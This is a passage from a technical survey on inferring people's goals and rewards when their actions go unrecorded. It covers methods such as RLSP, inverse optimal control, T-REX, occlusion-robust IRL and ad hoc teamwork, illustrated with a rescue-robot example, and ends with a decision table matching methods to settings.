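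The inferred reward usually ranks the observed state highest, because the method assumes that Alice was working towards it. A robot that followed this reward alone would therefore often do nothing, so Shah and colleagues added it to the reward in the robot's instructions, using a weight they tuned. The assumption that Alice was working towards the observed state can also be wrong. A later paper points out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it.

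### Simulating the past in larger worlds

That later paper extends RLSP to worlds with too many histories to enumerate. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, train two models to sample plausible histories instead. One guesses the action that led to a state. The other guesses the previous state, given that action and the state it led to. (An ordinary inverse dynamics model has an easier job, because it receives both states.) Each update of the reward has three steps:

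1. Simulate backwards from the observed state.
2. From the state where that simulation ends, simulate forwards with a policy trained on the current estimate of the reward.
3. Raise the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulations, and lower it for features that are more common in the forward ones.

If the current estimate wrongly implies that Alice likes broken vases, she breaks the vase in the forward simulations. The backward simulations start from an intact vase, so the vase stays intact throughout. The update then raises the reward for intact vases.

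The extended method, Deep RLSP, also learns the features, by training a neural network to compress and reconstruct states from other experience in the environment. Lindner and colleagues separate this step from learning the reward because one state contains too little information to learn both. A network that learned both together could simply assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state.

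Deep RLSP was tested on a simulated pendulum and the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. Given a few states from a policy trained on the true reward, it performed fairly well on that reward. In some cases it reproduced a skill, such as balancing on the front leg, from a single state.

The states included each joint's speed as well as its position, so they were more informative than a photograph. They also came from policies trained for the task, which makes them better evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to do than the state of a typical living room. The method no longer needs a hand-written transition model, but it still needs a simulator.

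### Hidden muscle commands and beliefs

Researchers who study movement have a more complete record, since they can track a hand throughout a reach. But they can't easily record the muscle commands or what the person believed about the positions of the hand and the target. They usually call actions *control signals*, and they call estimating the costs behind them *inverse optimal control*.

Because the beliefs are hidden, the sequence of states no longer has the Markov property from the researcher's point of view, a problem that the goal-inference methods avoided. Earlier positions help to predict the next one even when the current position is known. For example, two rescuers at the same spot in a smoky corridor will probably move differently if one has just passed the exit and knows where it is, while the other came from the opposite direction and doesn't.

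Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human* *Sensorimotor System*, restore the property by adding the person's belief b to the state. The next state and belief, taken together, depend only on the current state and belief, apart from random noise. The researcher can't observe b, but can keep a probability distribution over it:

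P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ) = ∫ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, bₜ) P(bₜ | s₁, …, sₜ) dbₜ

The integral averages over all the beliefs the person might have. At each step, the algorithm predicts the next state and belief, calculates how probable the observed state was, and uses that state to revise the distribution over beliefs. Multiplying the probabilities from all the steps gives the likelihood of a set of costs. The muscle commands don't appear as a separate variable because the human model calculates them from the belief. To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm approximates the distributions as Gaussian and tracks only their means and covariances.

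The cost of effort can affect the positions people reach, because they trade effort against accuracy. Suppose a target is 10 cm away, a command of size u moves the hand u cm, and the person minimises (10 − u)² + cu², where c is the weight on effort. The best command is 10/(1 + c), so a hand that typically stops at 8 cm implies a c of 0.25. But if each unit of command moves the hand 2 cm, the same stopping point implies a c of 1. So a researcher can't infer the cost of effort from positions alone without knowing how commands move the hand.

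The 2021 method handles linear systems in which larger commands cause more variable movements. On simulated reaches, its average error in three cost parameters was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error was 1.766 for a version that ignored the extra variability, and 0.702 even for a version with the correct average amount of noise. The accuracy of the inferred costs therefore depends heavily on how the noise is modeled.

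Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to reaching movements recorded from a macaque. Movements simulated with the estimated costs looked much like the recorded ones. This shows that the model fits the data well, but it can't show that the estimates are correct, because the monkey's true costs are unknown.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, extend the approach to non-linear systems, such as an arm with two joints, by approximating the system as linear around each recorded movement. They estimated four parameters for each task: the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the noise in movement and the noise in perception. For each task, they simulated 50 movements with each of 100 sets of parameters. The median errors, as a percentage of the true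 value, were:

| Task | Method that tracks beliefs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The baseline calculates the control signal that best explains each movement and then applies maximum causal entropy IRL as if that signal had been recorded. It has no model of what the person can perceive. Even with the true control signals, it estimated the noise poorly, so guessing the missing actions explains only part of the gap between it and the belief-tracking method. The simulations followed the same assumptions as the belief-tracking method, which gave that method a further advantage.

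Another experiment shows why beliefs matter when inferring costs. A simulated agent first moved towards a light, where it could see its own position more accurately, before going to its target. The belief-tracking method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, while the baseline inferred that the agent liked being near the light. In a broader test with 100 sets of parameters, the two methods estimated the attraction to light about equally well. The baseline located the target more accurately but failed completely to estimate how well the agent could see.

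The method requires the researcher to know the form of the equations for movement and perception, though not every parameter in them. Straub and colleagues expect it to be inaccurate when a belief has several peaks, such as when a rescuer thinks the exit is either far to the left or far to the right.

### Governors' hidden effort

Economists often know neither the actions nor the transition model. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, study people who choose between making an effort and shirking while an outside observer sees only the results. Their method compares the same kind of decision at different times, where Schur's compared different demonstrators. In the simplest version, it has four main conditions:

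- Each choice has the same effect in every period.
- A choice changes only the average of the next state. The random variation around that average is the same for both choices.
- People in the same state make an effort more often in one period than in another.
- The observer knows that effort leads to a higher state on average.

Suppose volunteers who make an effort clear an average of 10 sacks of rubble in the next hour, and those who don't clear 6. Early in the shift 75% make an effort, but near the end only 25% do. The observer knows none of these numbers and sees only that the average falls from 9 sacks to 7, while the variance is 4 both times. If μ is the mean, v the variance, and m₁ and m₀ the unknown averages with and without effort, then

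m₁ + m₀ = (v_early − v_late + μ_early² − μ_late²) / (μ_early − μ_late) = (4 − 4 + 81 − 49) / (9 − 7) = 16

A longer formula that also uses the skewness of the results gives the product of the two averages, which is 60. Only 10 and 6 have this sum and product. An early average of 9 is three quarters of the way from 6 to 10, so 75% of the volunteers were making an effort. The size and shape of the random variation are unknown, but it cancels because it is the same in both periods.

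The first condition is the most likely to fail. If tired volunteers clear fewer sacks with the same effort, the method can misclassify fatigue as shirking. The second condition fails at the junction, where the direction a person chooses affects which directions they can slip in. For discrete states, Hu and Xin instead require two state variables that change independently of each other once the choice is fixed.

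To estimate people's preferences as well, they use *sieve maximum likelihood*, which replaces each unknown function with a flexible formula, such as a polynomial, and finds the coefficients that make the recorded states most probable. For each set of coefficients, a planning calculation gives the probability of effort in every state and period. In their simplest simulation, the true cost of effort was 0.30, and the average estimate was 0.35 with 100 simulated people and 0.33 with 10,000. The true value people placed on a higher state was 0.80, but the estimates were 0.85 and 0.87, so more data didn't remove that error.

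Hu and Xin then applied the method to 142 US governors between 1950 and 2000, all serving four-year terms after which they couldn't run again. The state was the logarithm of state spending per person, and the hidden action was whether the governor made an effort. The estimated probabilities of shirking were:

| Governors | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
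| In their first term | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| In their second term | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Shirking became 18 percentage points more likely over the course of the term. The estimated cost of effort was lower for second-term governors, possibly because voters had re-elected the more competent ones.

The direction of the trend is partly built into the model. Effort burdens a governor now and raises only later spending, so governors in the model have less reason to make an effort as the term runs out. The label "effort" is also debatable, because it refers to whichever choice raises spending, so a governor who worked hard to cut the budget would count as shirking. If legislatures cooperate less with a departing governor, the same effort has less effect in year 4, which violates the first condition. Hu and Xin (2020) dropped the governors from the abstract of a revised version.

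### Ranking the recordings

All these methods need a model of how people choose. Someone who can judge the recordings may be able to supply the missing information more easily. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduce T-REX, which learns a reward from state sequences ranked from worst to best. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two recordings, the model's probability that the second is better is

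exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A neural network gives each state a reward, and training adjusts the network so that this probability is high whenever the second recording ranks higher. If the first recording's rewards total 1 and the second's total 3, the probability is 0.88. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the original IRL inequalities, but it fits the rankings badly because it gives a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

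Learning the reward requires no actions, transition model or practice in the environment. Training a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning does require practice.

The policy can also surpass the demonstrators. If the robot runs faster in each higher-ranked recording, the network can learn to reward speed, and so give even higher rewards to speeds beyond any demonstrated. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. It also learned from recordings of a gradually improving learner, with later attempts ranked above earlier ones.

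For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues recorded a program at different stages of its training and ranked the recordings by the true reward. They used as few as nine recordings for some tests, but cut them into short clips to make 5,000 training pairs. Human judges would make more mistakes, although T-REX still performed well when the researchers added errors to the rankings. A more serious risk is that something irrelevant correlates with the ranking. If all the best rescue exercises took place in daylight, for example, the network might learn to reward daylight.

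T-REX learned nothing about effort in these tests. The simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces was added by hand. That penalty alone didn't make the robots run, so the learned reward was still necessary.

### Tasks with several stages

A reward can also depend on what has already happened. A rescuer might go east at the junction to fetch a medical kit and north once they have it. A *reward machine* represents such a task as a set of stages, with rules for moving from one stage to the next and a reward for each move.

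Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the stages and the places that trigger a change of stage. Despite the title, their method also assumes that the observer knows the probability of each action, given the current and earlier states. They acknowledge that in practice the observer would estimate these probabilities from state-action records.

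The method looks for pairs of histories that end in the same place but lead to different action probabilities. The two histories in a pair must have reached different stages of the task, because nothing else in the model could explain the difference. A logic solver searches for a set of stages and triggers that separates all such pairs.

In a 4 × 4 grid, the method used histories of up to nine states to correctly recover a delivery task and a patrol of four rooms, except for the names of the stages and triggers. The patrol produced 414 million pairs of histories, which took up about 25 gigabytes. A version that chose the most informative pairs used 292,000 and took about half as long.

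The rescue robot could still adapt the idea. If people at the same junction go east 49% of the time after one history and 23% after another, their choices must have differed, provided the history doesn't affect how they slip. The robot could therefore separate many of the stages from the states alone, but it might miss some because different choices can produce the same next-state frequencies. To estimate the reward for each stage, it would need to recover the action probabilities, for example by using a known transition model.

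### Costs that leave no trace

Each method replaces the missing actions with a different kind of information.

| Method | Record | What replaces the actions |
|---|---|---|
| RLSP | One state | A transition model, features, a starting distribution and the length of the history |
| Deep RLSP | One or a few states | A simulator and experience of the environment |
| Inverse optimal control | Movements over time | Equations for movement, perception and noise |
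| Hu and Xin's method | States of many people in several periods | Choices with constant effects but changing frequencies |
| T-REX | Several sequences of states | A ranking |
| Reward machine inference | Histories of states | Action probabilities, so it isn't a true state-only method |

Effort is among the hardest costs to infer because it depends on the action rather than the state. RLSP and T-REX leave it out, since they learn rewards that depend only on states. Inverse optimal control and Hu and Xin's method can estimate effort only because it changes something visible, such as where the hand stops or how much a governor spends. When two actions have the same visible effect, such as holding a patient's head still with tense or relaxed muscles, an observer can't tell from the states that one is more tiring.

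Preferences about things that people never had a chance to affect are just as hard to infer. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone wants it there, but RLSP would not infer this preference, because the oxygen would be there whatever people wanted.

A designer can write such preferences into the reward by hand, as Brown and colleagues did with joint forces. The designer can also make some of a rescuer's effort visible by including their heart rate or the pressure on their gloves in the recorded state.

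## Which method suits which setting

The setting usually determines what can be recorded, though a designer can sometimes make inference easier by adding a sensor, such as a glove that measures grip. A powered wheelchair can log every push of the joystick, a camera at a crossing captures only where people are, and smoke can hide a rescuer for minutes. Settings also differ in whether anyone can list the goals beforehand, and in how much behaviour the observer sees before it has to act.

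### Joystick users

Someone who steers a robot arm or a wheelchair with a joystick produces state-action pairs without extra effort, but the command isn't always the movement they want. A tremor can push the stick sideways, or the user may misjudge how far the arm will swing. Behaviour cloning would copy these errors, so the commands are more useful as evidence about the user's goal.

The goals are often easy to list, because a table holds only a few objects and a flat has only a few doors. For Jain and Argall's assistive system, Hoffman and colleagues give the update for a goal g after each observation θ as

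P(g | θ₀, …, θₜ) ∝ P(θₜ | g, θ₀, …, θₜ₋₁) × P(g | θ₀, …, θₜ₋₁)

This likelihood can depend on earlier observations, unlike the human model at the junction, so a designer could allow for a tremor that affects many commands in a row. Hoffman and colleagues add that some shared-control systems have no list of goals and spread the probability over the robot's whole operating space.

A robot can also help without estimating the final goal. In the Lunar Lander experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the system treated the player's intention as the state they expected to reach next, and chose the command

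a = argmin D(T_believed(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

where D is the KL divergence, a_user is the player's command, and the two Ts are the believed and real transition models. For example, suppose a wheelchair user nudges the stick expecting to roll 20 cm, but the chair would really roll 40 cm. The system would send the motors whichever command rolls the chair 20 cm.

Each of the 12 participants played 45 episodes with this help and 45 without. Some had the help first, so the system used a model fitted to earlier participants' play. When the researchers later fitted a model to each participant's own unassisted play, it matched the earlier one. A new user may therefore get useful help before providing any data, at least when most people misjudge the controls in the same way. A user with a tremor would probably need a personal model.

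The questionnaire also had separate items for commands and intentions. Agreement that "my actions were carried out" did not rise significantly (from 4.83 to 5.50 on the seven-point scale), while agreement that the game carried out players' *intended* actions rose by 2.5 points. Players seem to have felt that the unassisted game more or less followed their commands but did not do what they intended.

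The method assumes that the user's beliefs about the controls stay the same. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people adapt to a robot's behaviour, so any inference about them quickly becomes outdated. An assistive robot would therefore need occasional periods of unassisted control to update its model.

### People and vehicles on camera

A camera at a crossing records the positions of cars and pedestrians many times a second, but not the drivers' use of the pedals or the pedestrians' muscle activity. Dividing the change in position by the time between frames gives the velocity. The curve of a car's path also gives the approximate angle of its front wheels, unless the car is skidding. For example, if a car has 2.7 m between its axles and follows a circle of radius 30 m, its front wheels are turned by about 5 degrees. IRL and motion forecasting can therefore work without a record of the controls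 if the tracking is accurate enough.

Small errors in position can cause large errors in velocity. Suppose a camera locates a pedestrian with a standard error of 5 cm. If the errors in different frames are independent, a velocity calculated from frames a tenth of a second apart has a standard error of about 0.7 metres per second, which is half normal walking speed. With frames a second apart, the standard error falls to 0.07 metres per second, but the pedestrian may have stopped or turned in the meantime.

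In *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015) tested this approach on hand movements in 120 depth-camera videos of activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. They defined the action as the hand's velocity, so they could calculate the missing action from the change in position between frames. They then used maximum causal entropy IRL to learn a separate cost function for each of nine activities, including reaching, pouring and eating.

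To interpret a new movement, the program calculated how well each combination of activity, target and duration explained the movement so far. It multiplied this likelihood by a prior that favoured nearby targets and activities that often followed the previous two. The table shows how often the program identified the current activity when it was given the boundaries between activities and when it had to infer them.

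| Share of movement seen | Boundaries known | Boundaries inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| 60% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last row are of little use to a robot that has to act before the hand arrives. The early scores are more useful, but besides movement, the program also used whether the hand was holding an object, which ruled out some activities. An earlier method reached 86.0% and 68.2% from whole movements, but the comparison isn't exact because Monfort and colleagues had merged and split some of the activity labels. Their program processed all 63 test movements in about a second, which is fast enough for real use.

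A robot that only has to avoid bumping into pedestrians doesn't need to infer their goals. Hoffman and colleagues found that most systems for robots moving among people predict the next few movements and rarely infer anything higher-level. One such system groups recorded walks into typical patterns and predicts that a new pedestrian will follow one of them.

In navigation apps, by contrast, the goal is known because drivers type in their destination, and the app needs a reward function that captures which routes they prefer. The choice of road is easy to recover from positions, and data are plentiful, so the main difficulty is computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) handles a road network with hundreds of millions of states by compressing the network and dividing the work by region. It also reports a trade-off between planners that predict a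 single route, which need little compute, and policies that allow for random choices, which need more but are more robust. Its algorithm has an adjustable planning horizon that controls this trade-off.

### Hidden people and objects

When something blocks the camera, some of the states are missing too. A robot could skip the blank frames, but doing so would sometimes throw away evidence.

Suppose smoke fills the square just east of the junction, and the colleague disappears after one step on the dry floor. They are in the smoke with probability 0.81 if they are heading for A and 0.07 if they are heading for B. If the camera never misses anyone in clear air, the disappearance raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.92, exactly as seeing the step would have. If the camera misses people in clear air 10% of the time, the likelihoods of the disappearance are 0.83 for A and 0.16 for B, and the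 probability of A rises to 0.84. A robot that skipped the blank frame would leave the probability at 0.5.

From then on, the robot doesn't have its colleague's exact position, so for each goal it has to store a probability for every possible position and update all of them at each step.

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, apply a similar sum to IRL. Their method needs an *observation model* O, which gives the probability of each camera reading o for each true state and action. The likelihood of a recording under reward R is

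P(readings | R) = Σ P(s₁) × Π O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) × π_R(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the outer sum runs over every possible sequence of states and actions. For a blocked frame, the method also adds up everything the camera might have shown, so the O term becomes 1. This treats the blockage itself as uninformative. The assumption is reasonable when a passer-by walks in front of the camera, but less so when trees hide particular places, as in the researchers' simulation of a fugitive crossing a forest.

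The main test used a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person. The researchers recorded 12 demonstrations, averaging four blocked states each, and estimated that about 30% of the remaining readings were wrong. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each of two learned policies. With the new method, 92% of the onions it threw in the bin were blemished, and it caught 77% of the blemished ones. With an older method that repeatedly guesses the hidden parts and refits the reward, these figures were 62% and 64%.

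Overall, the robot sorted 41 onions correctly with the new method and 31 with the old one. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two batches contained different numbers of blemished onions and the robot's vision could misjudge an onion with either policy. Still, the robot learned a useful policy from only 12 imperfect recordings. A factory could realistically collect such recordings, since the same task repeats all day.

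### Joining a team in an emergency

In an emergency, the robot may see only a few steps before it has to choose a task, and it can't ask its new teammates for demonstrations. But the mission usually limits the possible goals to a short list. Researchers call joining a team without prior coordination *ad hoc teamwork*.

Ribeiro (2025), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments*, presents a method called BOPA that infers the task from states without seeing the teammate's actions. The designer prepares a library of tasks, each with an assumed teammate policy. For every task k, averaging over the teammate's possible actions gives a transition model P_k that depends only on the robot's own action. After each step, the update is

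new P(k) ∝ old P(k) × P_k(s′ | s, a_robot)

This is the sum over unseen actions from the rescue robot's update, calculated in advance. It also lets the robot's own movements change the state.

Ribeiro tested BOPA in a simulated grid where two partners had to press two buttons at the same time. The buttons could be in any of three arrangements, and only the teammate knew which one was correct. On a 5 × 5 grid, over 32 trials, the average numbers of steps were:

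| Teammate | Robot knows the task | Robot infers the task | Robot moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 5.3 | 5.8 | 104.7 |
| Fails to act 30% of the time | 6.7 | 8.5 | 103.3 |
| Moves at random | 85.7 | 168.8 | 1,120.4 |

Inferring the task added half a step with a competent teammate and about two steps with a distracted one. A randomly moving teammate provides no evidence about the task, but the robot still treats each step as purposeful. On average, this seems to have roughly doubled the time, though the results varied so much that the true factor could be quite different.

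BOPA then picks actions by blending the best policies for each task in proportion to the tasks' probabilities. In the earlier example with two corridors and the stairs, the blend would never take the stairs, because they weren't the best choice for any single goal. It would go west 40% of the time and east 60%, for an average value of 61.6, although the stairs were worth 80. A designer can pair BOPA's inference with one of the better decision rules.

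Preparing the library can take a long time. In Ribeiro's tests of an extension that handles partly hidden states, solving one task took an average of 43 seconds in an environment with about 100 states, and almost 12 hours in one with 4,831. A rescue service would have to prepare its library before an alarm, using the floor plans of the buildings it expects to enter.

A related system has worked with real people, although in a laboratory. In *HOTSPOT*, Ribeiro, Henriques and colleagues (2024) divided a room into five areas and placed three coloured balls in them to represent toxic waste. A person picked up the balls, and a mobile robot had to bring its container to collect them. The robot couldn't see the person. It knew its own location, detected when a ball landed in the container, and could ask the person where they were. From this it had to infer which of two arrangements of balls was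 right.

The researchers report that the team finished in a near-optimal number of steps and the robot's speech processing was about 80% accurate. But the participants knew the rules, moved one area at a time and had only two possible tasks. The trial shows that a robot can infer a task without seeing its partner, but it gives little evidence of how well this would work with smoke, noise and frightened people.

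### Policies prepared in advance

A robot can also build its library through practice instead of planning for each task. In *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025), the robot practises with each known team and task and learns one policy for each combination, while a neural network learns to recognise the combination from the robot's own actions and what it can see nearby. The method never uses teammates' actions or the full state. When the robot joins a team, it blends its policies using the network's probabilities, as BOPA does. The 2026 version of *RecBayes* argues that human teams require this kind of method because a robot can't directly observe what people intend to do.

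However, the teammates in the experiments were programs, and the scores make the results look better than they are. The researchers used a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and an original team member scores 1, and they call anything above 0.90 near optimal. In one 10 × 10 world where the agents had to catch prey, RecBayes scored 0.89 when it had to identify the task. But its team took an average of 59.4 steps, compared with 16.3 when a similar agent knew the task and 12.1 with the original member. The score is high only because the team took 457.7 steps with the random agent.

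When the task was known and only the team's strategy was uncertain, RecBayes needed 18.8 steps in the same world, about as many as an agent that knew the strategy. A wrong guess about the task seems to hurt an assistant's performance more than a wrong guess about how its partners will carry it out.

A rescue service could build a similar library from a small set of logged exercises in which trainees carry a controller and press the direction they intend to move before each step. With 200 presses, the robot could estimate the probability of choosing the best direction to within about 0.025, and the probability z of moving in the chosen direction to within about 0.015. It could then use the state-only update in a real emergency, when people would not need to carry controllers.

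### When to ask

If the probabilities stay almost equal, the robot can ask. HOTSPOT decides when to do so by measuring how uncertain the robot is about the current state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If H is this uncertainty, the robot picks the action with the largest

(1 − H) × value for the task + H × value for gathering information

averaged over the possible tasks and states. A very uncertain robot therefore asks its partner where they are, while a confident one gets on with the job.

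Imani and Lan argue in *Communication-as-Control* (2026) that teammates should communicate only when uncertainty could change a decision one of them is about to make, rather than whenever it reaches a fixed level. They don't test this principle, but the reasoning is sound. If the colleague is equally likely to be doing either of two tasks upstairs, and the robot would work downstairs in both cases, finding out which task it is wouldn't change what the robot does.

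The value of a perfect answer is the gap between choosing after hearing it and choosing now:

Σ P(g) maxₐ Q_g(a) − maxₐ Σ P(g) Q_g(a)

In the example with the corridors and stairs, a robot that knew the goal could always earn 100, while one that took the stairs without asking would earn 80, so an answer about the goal is worth 20.

A robot can have more reason to ask when it is more confident. Suppose it is 95% sure that its colleague won't return through a fire door. Closing the door earns 100 if the robot is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong, while leaving it open earns nothing. Closing it without asking is worth 45 on average, but asking first raises this to 95. The answer is therefore worth 50, more than twice as much as in the less certain case. Misheard answers and the time a busy rescuer needs to reply both reduce the value of asking.

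### Software users on screen

A program that monitors someone's screen can recover most of their clicks, but Lu and colleagues found that it can miss most key presses in screen recordings.

Sometimes the best evidence of a user's goal is a key press that the screen doesn't show. When a paragraph disappears from a document, the screen looks the same whether the user cut it to paste elsewhere or deleted it for good. Suppose people who want to move a paragraph cut it 95% of the time and otherwise delete and retype it, while people who want to remove it use "cut" 20% of the time and "delete" the rest. A logged "cut" is then almost 5 times as likely from someone moving the paragraph as from someone removing it, whereas screenshots don't help distinguish the two goals until the paragraph reappears.

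The goals are also much harder to list than in a rescue, since a user might want anything from a corrected total to a redesigned chart. A language model could suggest possible goals based on the text on the screen, and inverse planning could then compare them. An assistant built into the software can log the clicks and keys, so relying on screenshots alone would rarely make sense. It can also wait for more evidence or ask the user, because an office user loses little by answering a short question.

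### A decision table

The rows run from the most informative record to the least.

| What the observer has | What to do | What this can produce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions that usually match what the person meant | Clone them, apply IRL or compare goals | A policy, a reward or the current goal | A vehicle with a logged controller |
| Logged commands that often go wrong | Model the errors, or the user's beliefs about the controls | The current goal or the next intended movement | An assistive arm or wheelchair |
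| States where each step has one likely cause | Reconstruct the actions, then treat them as logged | A policy, a reward or the current goal | Tracked cars and hands, mouse clicks |
| States with several possible causes, and a safe simulator | Practise until the transitions match | A policy | A walking robot |
| States with several possible causes, a transition model, a human model and a list of goals | Sum over the possible actions | A probability for each listed goal | A rescuer on rubble |
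| Partial views, and earlier practice with each known task | Train a classifier and one policy per task | The likely task and a way to help with it | Joining a familiar kind of team |
| States with gaps or errors, and a model of the sensor | Sum over the hidden states as well as the actions | A reward or goal, with more uncertainty | Smoke, or a crowded factory |
| Only a final state | Simulate the past, or rank goals by distance | A rough reward or a ranking of goals | A room after people have left |

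A robot may need several of these rows in a single search. While it follows its colleague across the rubble, it can sum over the possible actions. When smoke hides the colleague, it has to sum over their possible positions too. If it then enters a room that the colleague has already left, it has only the final state. Asking over the radio may then be quicker than any of these calculations.
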